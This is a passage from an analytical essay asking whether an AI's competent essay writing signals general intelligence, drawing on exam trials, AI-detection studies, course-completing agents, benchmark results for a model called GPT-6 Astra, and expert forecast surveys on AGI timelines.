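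*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Reading. In the summer of 2023, the researchers set up accounts for 33 fictitious students and submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home exams in five psychology modules. They removed reference lists and did some formatting, but otherwise left the text alone. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, flagged only 4 of the 63 submissions. The other 59 earned marks about half a degree class (roughly 5 percentage points) above the real students'.

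Forty-six of those submissions were sets of four short answers of up to 200 words each, and only 17 were essays, of up to 1,500 words. GPT-4 couldn't reliably write an essay that long at once, so the researchers asked it to continue and joined the pieces together. The 14 second-year essays had a higher median mark than the students' essays. The three final-year essays came out toward the bottom of the class, and three student essays picked at random would have matched or beaten them about four times out of five. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that final-year work may demand more abstract reasoning, but they are reluctant to read much into three essays.

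The students had eight hours at home with their books and the internet, and some of them probably used ChatGPT, in which case the trial partly compared AI with AI. Even so, if "competent" means a pass or a typical mark, AI met that standard for essays in 2023. The evidence is firm for short essays but weaker for advanced university work.

### Whether a marker can tell

Markers at Reading flagged none of the 17 essays, but they had up to several hundred scripts in a module, and flagging one meant raising a concern about a student's conduct. *ArguGPT* (2023) describes a more direct test, in which 43 English instructors had to decide whether essays came from people or machines. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and reached 68% after seeing the answers to the first round. They did best with weak human essays and strong machine ones, apparently because they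 expected machines to write better than students.

A program trained on the same collection did far better than the instructors, sorting the essays correctly more than 99% of the time, so the texts did differ in ways that the instructors often missed. Detectors face harder cases in real classrooms. According to a committee report that MIT (2026) published in August, some are reasonably accurate on purely AI-generated text but are unlikely to catch a student who used AI for an outline or to edit a section. They may also mistake the writing of non-native speakers for a machine's, and students can use "humanizer" programs to remove the signs that detectors look for.

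Readers of college applications can also tell AI essays from human ones to some extent. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), readers with admissions experience rated how likely each of 50 human and 50 AI essays was to be AI-written. Most of them gave the AI essays higher ratings on average, but with many errors. Those essays were personal statements, though, and a teacher marking coursework doesn't usually expect to read about the writer's life.

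Being hard to detect is a poor measure of competence. Markers at Reading had guidance to watch for answers that seemed "too good to be true," so better writing could make a system easier to catch. A developer who only wanted to fool the markers could have added mistakes.

### Marks since 2025

Newer models have earned top marks, though the clearest cases come from law exams, not coursework essays. A law exam typically asks for a long written analysis of an invented case. Law professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reports that in spring 2025 o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B, and that the professors saw fixable reasons for two of its lowest grades. Three semesters earlier, answers from the older GPT-4-turbo would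 have received grades between D and B+.

ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better than o3 in a repeat of the experiment a year later. Five of o3's eight grades had been below A+, so there was room to improve.

A grade on a curve depends on how the other students did, so these A+s are harder to dismiss than an A in a course where most students get one. Higher Ed Dive reports that Harvard will start capping undergraduate As in fall 2027, amid concerns about grade inflation.

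AI can also compete with the people who mark essays. In one trial, 16 law professors compared anonymous answers to questions about contract law, some written by AI and some by other professors, and preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Stanford University, 2026). However, the trial was about tutoring, and explaining something well to a confused student is different from defending a claim over several pages.

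A single mark should carry little weight. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five people independently marked the same physics essays, some written by students and some by AI. Two markers differed by about 7 marks on average, and they hardly agreed about which essays were better. The correlation between their rankings averaged 0.054, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If the essays were all of similar quality, markers could easily disagree about the order while roughly agreeing about the level. Another teacher might have given the whaling essay a 4 or a 7.

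Researchers can make marks more consistent. In the experiment described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders first studied two sample essays with suggested scores, and they had a better chance of a $10 bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders. This should produce more agreement, although a grader can also earn the bonus by guessing what the others will like.

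MIT's committee made the broadest recent claim, concluding that AI can already give credible or reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum," including essays, proofs, science problems and code. The committee included students, staff and faculty from every school at MIT. In spring 2026 it met weekly, held listening sessions, reviewed other universities' policies and surveyed the campus. But MIT reports no trial in which instructors graded AI's work without knowing its source. The survey, which drew 1,632 responses (a 12% response rate), asked how people used AI and how they felt about it, so it doesn't measure the quality of AI's essays.

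The finding is best treated as the judgment of experienced instructors who set and mark these assignments. It is good evidence that AI's work would pass, but weaker evidence that it would earn an A, since "credible" and "reasonable" are modest praise.

### Agents that take the whole course

A student who gets an essay from a chatbot still has to find the assignment, paste it in and submit the result. AI agents, which can operate websites on a user's behalf, can now do these steps too. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Advait Paliwal launched an agent called Einstein for students who use Canvas, the software through which many colleges run their courses. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* reports his claims that it would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join discussions. It would keep working while the student slept, according to a news story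 quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Paliwal soon took the website down, after the company that owns Canvas sent a cease-and-desist letter.

Other agents can do much the same. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) relays reports from community college instructors that general-purpose agents can log into Canvas and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments. Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students' online courses*, which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, reports that by August 2026 students could hand an entire online course to an agent with instructions as simple as "log in and complete my quiz."

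These accounts are fairly good evidence that agents can complete the steps of an online course. But none includes grades from a controlled trial, and the most sweeping claims about Einstein came from its maker.

The closest study to such a trial is older and didn't involve an agent. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) gave ChatGPT 115 pieces of work from a semester-long engineering course at the University of Illinois, using the minimal effort of a lazy student. The work ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming and long analytical writing. ChatGPT earned 82%, a B, against a class average of 85%. Larson (2025), in *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*, adds that this was the free version, and that it got an A on structured questions but only 62 on open-ended ones. An essay is more like the open-ended questions, so the overall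 B may overstate how well the model writes.

Newer models would probably score higher, but people supplied the assignments in the trial, so it did not test what an agent can do on its own. An agent that earned good grades in forty online courses would come close to passing Goertzel's university test, except that it would not have sat in a classroom, but nobody appears to have published such a transcript.

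### Top scores for nonsense

How much a good mark shows depends on what the marker pays attention to. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates gave an extreme demonstration of this by building the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces pages of gibberish. One of its essays contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

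Perelman submitted that essay to a practice website for the GRE admissions test, where a program called e-rater gave it 6 out of 6. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he submitted 38 essays and 16 of them received the top score. None scored below 4, which is the GRE writing score that "A Definition of AGI" accepts as enough for all its writing points, so it matters who or what awards the score.

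E-rater couldn't follow an argument. It estimated quality from features that tend to go with high marks in students' essays, such as long words, rare words, and the number and length of paragraphs. Total length mattered a great deal. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the 1,000-word limit. Perelman compares these features to shelves of books in a house, which usually mean that the owner reads a lot, though a decorator may have bought them by the foot.

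The shortcut works fairly well for students who are trying to make sense, because they tend to pick up rare words and the ability to write at length as they learn to write well. BABEL used long words without having learned to write well, so these features did not indicate writing skill in its essays.

This doesn't show that language models write nonsense. Human readers easily recognize BABEL's essays (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), whereas the teachers who read ChatGPT's essays preferred them to students'. Marking software has also improved. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Grading Machines*, found that when language models graded law exams with a detailed rubric, their grades correlated with a human grader's at up to 0.93.

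But human markers use shortcuts too. A teacher with a hundred essays to read may take fluent sentences and a clear structure as signs that the writer has thought about the subject. That is often a fair guess about a student, because most people find it hard to write clearly about something they don't understand. Language models write fluently on almost every subject, so their fluency is much weaker evidence of how well they understand any one of them. The Todai Robot's history program similarly earned some of its marks by including the required terms in sentences copied from textbooks.

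### What a teacher infers about the writer

The teacher who marked the whaling essay commented that the student seemed to understand the topic well, which is a natural thing to write about a fifteen-year-old. The teacher set the essay only to find out whether the student had read the material, remembered it and thought about it. The text is evidence of this only if the student wrote it.

A course at Brown University shows how badly the inference can fail. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that Roberto Serrano's economics students averaged 96% on a take-home exam, compared with 65% to 80% in earlier classes. Many used the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced when Serrano gave it the questions. He made the final exam supervised, and the average fell to 48.6%. Eighteen of the 86 students dropped the course. The two exams had different questions, so a harder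 final may explain part of the fall, but hardly any students came close to their earlier score.

The same article describes two much larger studies in which better marks for the work evidently didn't mean that the students had learned more. One followed more than 26,000 Chinese school students for 30 months. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%. The other covered more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university and found that the share of As in courses heavy on writing and programming rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of unsupervised homework.

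MIT's committee therefore encourages instructors to use oral exams, or to pair take-home work with a conversation in class. Turing wanted similar questioning for the machine that wrote a sonnet.

Whether a model counts as AGI depends less on the quality of its essay than on the other abilities a teacher would infer from it. When a student writes a decent essay on whaling, a teacher can safely guess that the student could also follow a lesson on another topic, add up a column of figures and plan the next day. Such guesses are less safe with a model, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig noted about exams, so these other abilities need separate tests.

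An oral exam would be a first step in testing what the writer of a good essay can do beyond the essay itself. Many students who had handed in ChatGPT's work would do badly in one, but a current language model might do very well. The model would still be answering in words, on a topic it had just written about, so the examiner would also have to set it quite different tasks.

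## Whether essay writing comes with the other abilities

A teacher can learn something about a student's other abilities from a good essay because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that this holds even for tests that seem to have little in common, which led to the idea of the g factor. Psychologists summarize the pattern with a weighted total of all the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this total typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation and helps to predict how people do at school and at work. A teacher who knows only that a student writes well can therefore expect the student to be above average at arithmetic too, though some good writers won't be.

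Psychologists still argue about the cause. One underlying capacity might raise all the scores, the tests might draw on overlapping skills, or the skills might help each other develop. The teacher can rely on the pattern without knowing which is right, because it has held up across so many tests and populations. But the human figures don't necessarily apply to machines, because developers decide what a system practices and can push one ability far ahead of the rest, as the builders of the Todai history program did. Researchers need to test machines to find out whether a good essay predicts a machine's other abilities.

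### Whether machine abilities rise together

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, treats language models as if they were people taking a set of mental tests. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, but eight benchmarks had enough to compare. All 28 pairs of these benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect). Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores, far more than in people.

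Some of this correlation only reflects the passage of time, since scores for two unrelated abilities will rise together if developers improve both every year. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's scores with those expected from its release date. The correlations stayed positive and the shared factor still accounted for 77% of the variation, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at programming.

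The "fall" in the title is much less certain. The factor's share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the next six months. On a slightly smaller set of tests, it was 64% for the latest period, but that figure comes from only four models. Krakauer thinks developers began to specialize, which is plausible, but replacing a few of the models could easily have changed the result.

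Krakauer also found that most correlations between the tests turn negative once the shared factor is removed, averaging -0.24, and took this as evidence that abilities partly trade off against each other. But the shared factor is roughly a model's average over the five tests, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about -0.25, even if there is no trade-off.

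The study shows that machine abilities can go together, but it supports the essay bar less than it might seem to. None of the five main tests involves writing an essay, and none involves hearing, remembering last week or operating other people's software. Developers also trained the models on much the same text and worked to raise their scores on these benchmarks. A correlation shows only how models rank against each other. The best essay writer among twenty models might also be the best at running a shop, even if none of them could keep it in business.

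Krakauer also gives each model an overall score, with the weakest of the 19 at 0 and the strongest at 100. GPT-3.5 scored 14 and GPT-4 scored 58. In the blind marking trial by Herbold and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote better short essays than the students, and GPT-4's essays got only slightly higher marks than GPT-3.5's. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the essay marks of these two were a poor guide to their other abilities.

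### From the essays of 2023 to the proofs of 2026

By late 2026, AI was often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

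The systems that now prove theorems and repair software are still language models, so developers did not have to start again with a different kind of machine for each job. People who saw generality in the essay-writing models can fairly feel encouraged by this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls the first week after GPT-4 finished training in 2022, when it could give "pretty sensible answers" to any question and earned the top mark on a high school biology exam. He says it was obvious to him then that the model would change the world, though not overnight.

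However, models did not gain the later abilities just by learning to write essays. Developers added long periods of practice on tasks whose answers a program can check, and ways for a model to reason at length before answering. Some abilities still arrived very late. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on unfamiliar puzzle games of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was writing law exam answers about as good as those that had earned o3 its A+s, so its writing was a very poor guide to whether it could learn a simple game, at least under the conditions of that test.

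This is a problem for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's comparison with ENIAC. Given enough time and memory, ENIAC's users could in principle have programmed it to carry out any calculation that a later computer can. But no instruction a user could type would make GPT-4 prove what later models have proved. OpenAI and its rivals built and trained those models as successors, whereas a student who writes a good essay at twenty may learn enough to prove a theorem at thirty. Progress since 2023 is good evidence that language models were a promising route to general abilities, but it counts against the claim that the models of 2023 already had them.

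### The claims made for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because prominent people called it AGI and many others then measured its abilities. Brockman ended the launch briefing on September 3, 2026, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, saying that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Earlier in the year he had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there," as R&D World reports.

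On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI in a post that said "AGI has arrived" and added that another 400,000 of Nvidia's chips were on their way. Huang had an obvious interest in saying so. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra, but adds that this doesn't make the claim false. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions," as quoted by Forrester.

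Huang's post didn't define AGI, but Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he and Nvidia have elsewhere defined it as AI that can pass professional certifications and standardized tests in many fields with top-tier scores. That is a higher standard than writing a competent essay, but it is the same kind of standard because it relies on exams written for people.

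A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the decades. These included Turing's imitation game, the robot student, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, Nilsson's employment test, and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't explain from how they built it. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed, and that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

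The society also warned against crediting one system with what several have done. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check. Claude, not Astra, found the Riemann proof. Various AI systems can write essays, prove famous conjectures and drive cars, but the question here is whether a single system that can write essays can also do the rest. A taxi's software, for example, can't write an essay.

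### Two scores on the same games

The best evidence that Astra is general comes from ARC-AGI-3, because its games are unfamiliar. The system gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal from what happens, and plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that suits the way OpenAI's models normally run.

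The difference comes from how much of its reasoning Astra keeps between moves. A language model usually reasons privately before it acts. With the standard software, Astra kept its written notes from one move to the next but lost the reasoning behind them. The other software kept the reasoning too, and condensed the record when it grew too long.

OpenAI had complained about this roughly five weeks before Astra's launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of its past moves. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote only a sixth as much text. The effect was even larger for Astra at the "low" reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5%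 with the standard software and 98.0% with the other.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and it will publish both scores from now on. The higher score seems to better reflect what Astra can do in ordinary use, because ChatGPT keeps the model's reasoning and people don't lose their train of thought after every move. But the lower score is also informative, because a job that lasts for months will eventually involve more reasoning than any record can hold, and the worker's success will then depend heavily on having written down the right things.

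Both scores are good by human standards. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The scored games are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even 62.7% is higher than an ordinary person would score. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to stay ahead in this kind of efficiency.

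### Mathematics and office work

Astra's results are much weaker on some tasks that people find far easier than research mathematics. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
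| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work by typed commands | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The OSWorld score includes credit for partly finished tasks, and Astra took about 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which got 31.4%, but it still fell short on most of the test. Fable 5.1 did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 65.0% to Astra's 57.2%.

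Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, since a test's designers can make it as difficult as they like. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, so the 41.4% doesn't show that an office worker would do better. Still, we wouldn't expect this profile in a person, since someone who could solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems would probably learn office software quite quickly. Brockman called the models of early 2026 "very jagged," superhuman at many tasks but struggling with some very basic ones.

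*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, suggests a reason for the unevenness. Developers improve a model by having many copies attempt a task and rewarding the attempts that succeed. They need a result that a program can check and a task that they can repeat exactly, thousands of times. Programming is ideal because every copy can work on an identical set of files. Shopping online is easy to check but hard to repeat, since Amazon would soon block a thousand agents using the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and programs, but that takes a lot of labor.

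If this is right, a machine acquires abilities in order of how easily developers can train them, which may have little to do with how hard people find them. Essays came early because the internet is full of prose. On this account, a competent essay is a sign that the machine had plenty of text to learn from, and is no particular reason to expect that it can book a venue well.

Newer models seem to depend less on this kind of preparation. Brockman says that OpenAI's staff spent much of 2026 writing instructions to teach its models how the company does things, and that several of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better ways by itself. Brockman's company sells the model, but his account fits the ARC-AGI-3 results and is consistent with increasing generality.

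### What critics say is missing

Some critics expect Astra to fail at simple tasks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, especially if physical tasks count, but he didn't give an example. Puzzle games would have been a good one a few months earlier.

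Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection to benchmark scores is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, where Astra had to discover the rules itself. But those games are much simpler than the real world, and the objection is still strong given the scores on office work.

The most specific criticism is that language models don't keep learning from experience, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that continuing to train a model on new material tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but gradually, and they don't usually lose an old skill when they learn a new one. Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever have called models' inability to keep learning a major obstacle to general intelligence, but Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying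 way" in 2026.

Brockman considers it a detail whether a model stores a memory in its internal values or in a file of notes. He cares more about whether the whole system can learn from its user and adapt, and he says notes have worked surprisingly well. Researchers can test for that ability, and several groups did so in 2026.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one of them, a worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. Each system played a game five or ten times and could use its experience from earlier rounds, but its internal values stayed fixed. These are some of the results, on a common scale where higher is better:

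| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The top human player reached a higher peak than any AI system, as Li and colleagues emphasize, but Astra had a better average than that player and improved slightly more. The human scores also come from the players with the highest peaks, so an ordinary player would presumably compare worse. The people explored more varied strategies, while the AI systems often settled for one that partly worked. On this evidence, such systems can now learn from experience, at least over a few rounds of a game.

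Longer, more realistic work is harder for AI systems. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five consecutive assignments, and learning from the earlier ones should help with the later ones. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, which used Anthropic's Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in only 23.3% of tasks. A system has to pass each assignment to reach the next, so one early mistake counts as several failures, and some failures may reflect a lack of skill at the work rather than an inability to learn from it. Feedback and the second try raised the pass rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points, even though the feedback explained what was wrong.

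Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tried to separate learning from the skill a system starts with. They found that AI agents often read too much into recent events or failed to reuse what they had learned in a later case. Special memory software didn't help, and systems did better when they kept the earlier material in view. Li and colleagues likewise found that complete records of past rounds could work better than summaries. A summary can turn a wrong guess into a rule, which the system can't check without the original record.

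Keeping everything in view works for ten rounds of a game but would be much harder over a year of work, unless models become able to take in far longer records, as some developers expect. Astra can already search its earlier work and keep notes on it, in an experimental feature of OpenAI's programming tool. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become worth the cost, so a fair test of lasting learning would have to run for about that long.

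## How far the date of AGI moves with the bar

AI met the essay bar in about 2023, but the best systems of 2026 still fail most realistic tests of learning on the job. Anyone who uses a stricter bar therefore dates AGI later. If AI meets that bar within a few years, the dispute over definitions will soon be moot, but if it takes a century, hardly anyone alive today will live to see it.

### Three bars for the same researchers

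The most useful evidence is a survey that put several bars to one group of people. In the spring of 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each answered a random selection of the questions. Combining the answers gives the year by which the researchers thought AI was as likely as not to reach each bar:

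- 2026 for a high school history essay that would earn high grades (the whaling question);
- 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that need no human help and beat workers at every task on both quality and cost;
- 2138 for full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Raising the bar from an essay to every task moved the date of AGI by 35 years, and raising it to every occupation moved the date by 112 years.

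The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), gives 2023 rather than 2026 as the year AI would have an even chance of being able to write the essay, but both dates come from the same survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how many years it would take for the essay to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The median answer for 50% was seven years, which gives Alexander's date. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median answers were 25%, 50% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so this half reached an even chance only in 2036. To combine the two halves, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged all the curves. The average reached 50% after 9.6 years, in 2026.

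The two formats collect the same information, but people consistently give later dates when the question supplies the years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate.

Alexander counts the essay as achieved in 2023 and was astonished that the experts had been exactly right. They look less accurate if we include the half who said 2036. The survey's forecasts for narrow tasks were still reasonable as a set. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected AI to reach nine of the milestones by March 2023, and that it had reached ten. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate.

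### Every task and every occupation

High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor should arrive at nearly the same time. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and writing up notes. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and everyone else's. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 77 years later.

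The plain medians are just as far apart. Among researchers asked for the probability of each milestone within 20 years, the median was 10% for high-level machine intelligence and 0.01% for full automation. Researchers asked when each milestone would have an even chance of happening gave medians of 50 years for automating one job, that of an AI researcher, and 40 years for machines that could do every task.

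Grace and colleagues randomly divided the researchers between the two questions, so few of them could have directly contradicted themselves. But two random groups of experts shouldn't disagree by 77 years about nearly the same event.

One likely cause is what respondents had been thinking about just before they answered. Those asked about full automation had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had some hard cases in mind. Those asked about "every task" had no such preparation, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that some people may have taken "automation" to mean that employers would adopt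 the machines, although the question was about what would be feasible. They don't know which explanation is right.

Alexander suspects that most of the researchers had no settled view. Someone who builds image-recognition programs may never have considered when machines will do everything, and has to answer on the spot. Small changes in the question's wording can therefore have a large effect on the answer.

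The 35-year gap between the essay and high-level machine intelligence is hard to interpret, because a change of wording that should have made almost no difference moved the date more than twice as far. The forecasts also varied by region. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America.

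### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 responses, and in October 2023, with 2,778. These are the combined forecasts from all three surveys:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
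| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The date for full automation first moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. The two dates stayed apart in every survey, so the effect of the wording wasn't a fluke of the first survey. The format of the question also mattered. In 2023, researchers who named years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

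The forecast for the essay became less accurate. By Alexander's measure, researchers in 2016 expected an AI to manage it in 2023, and researchers in 2022 expected it in 2025. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the 2022 survey closed, and Alexander's judges credited it with five milestones that the researchers had put between four and ten years away. The researchers also did not expect a program that could win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though the judges thought one had existed since 2019.

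Alexander compares this to "Platt's law," the observation that people always forecast transformative AI about 30 years from whenever they are speaking. If forecasters choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, the date will slip as time passes. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone slipped by three years, about halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. Even in 2023, after a year of rapid progress, most milestones looked further off than they had in 2016. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the surveys and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier.

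Researchers in the 2023 survey also gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Oddly, that put the date at 2050, three years after the date they gave for machines being able to do every task. AI solved two Millennium Prize problems in the autumn of 2026, about three years after the survey. The AGI Society credits an internal OpenAI model with the Navier–Stokes proof, and Understanding AI reported Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician guided Claude, so the second proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's condition that people give no further help.

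### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn or lose points for accuracy. Its combined forecast gives more weight to people who have been right before. Two of its most popular AI questions ask when someone will announce a general AI system, and they set different bars. As Alexander summarizes them, the easier one requires a system that can

- pass the SAT;
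- interpret ambiguous sentences;
- play video games.

The harder one requires a system that can

- answer expert-level questions on any subject;
- pass job interviews for programmers;
- assemble a construction kit.

Both also require the system to pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. Neither list of requirements includes an essay, and a system that could only write essays would fail both.

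The forecast for the easier question began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could find. It dropped sharply again around April 2022, when Google described PaLM, a language model that used much the same methods as GPT-3 with more computing power. PaLM's results suggested that developers could keep improving models just by making them bigger. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly moved the forecast. If the estimate made in 2023 was right, the one from three years earlier was off by about 25 years.

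In February 2025, the Metaculus forecast was October 2027 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and July 2032 for the harder question. By July 2026, the forecasts were September 3, 2027, and November 8, 2030. The forecast for the harder question had moved 20 months earlier. The easier question's forecast had barely changed, although it had been as late as June 2028 a month before. The gap between the two shrank from 57 months to 38.

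The easier question was still open in July 2026, so Metaculus had not accepted any one system as meeting all the conditions. The academic conditions can't be much of an obstacle, since AI was already scoring about average on the SAT in 2022. The conditions most likely to be unmet are the video games and the Turing test. GPT-4.5 persuaded most of its judges in 2025 that it was human, but the question's rules require a single system to meet every condition, and somebody has to organize the test. Astra's success with unfamiliar games in September suggests that AI may soon meet the video game condition.

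### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

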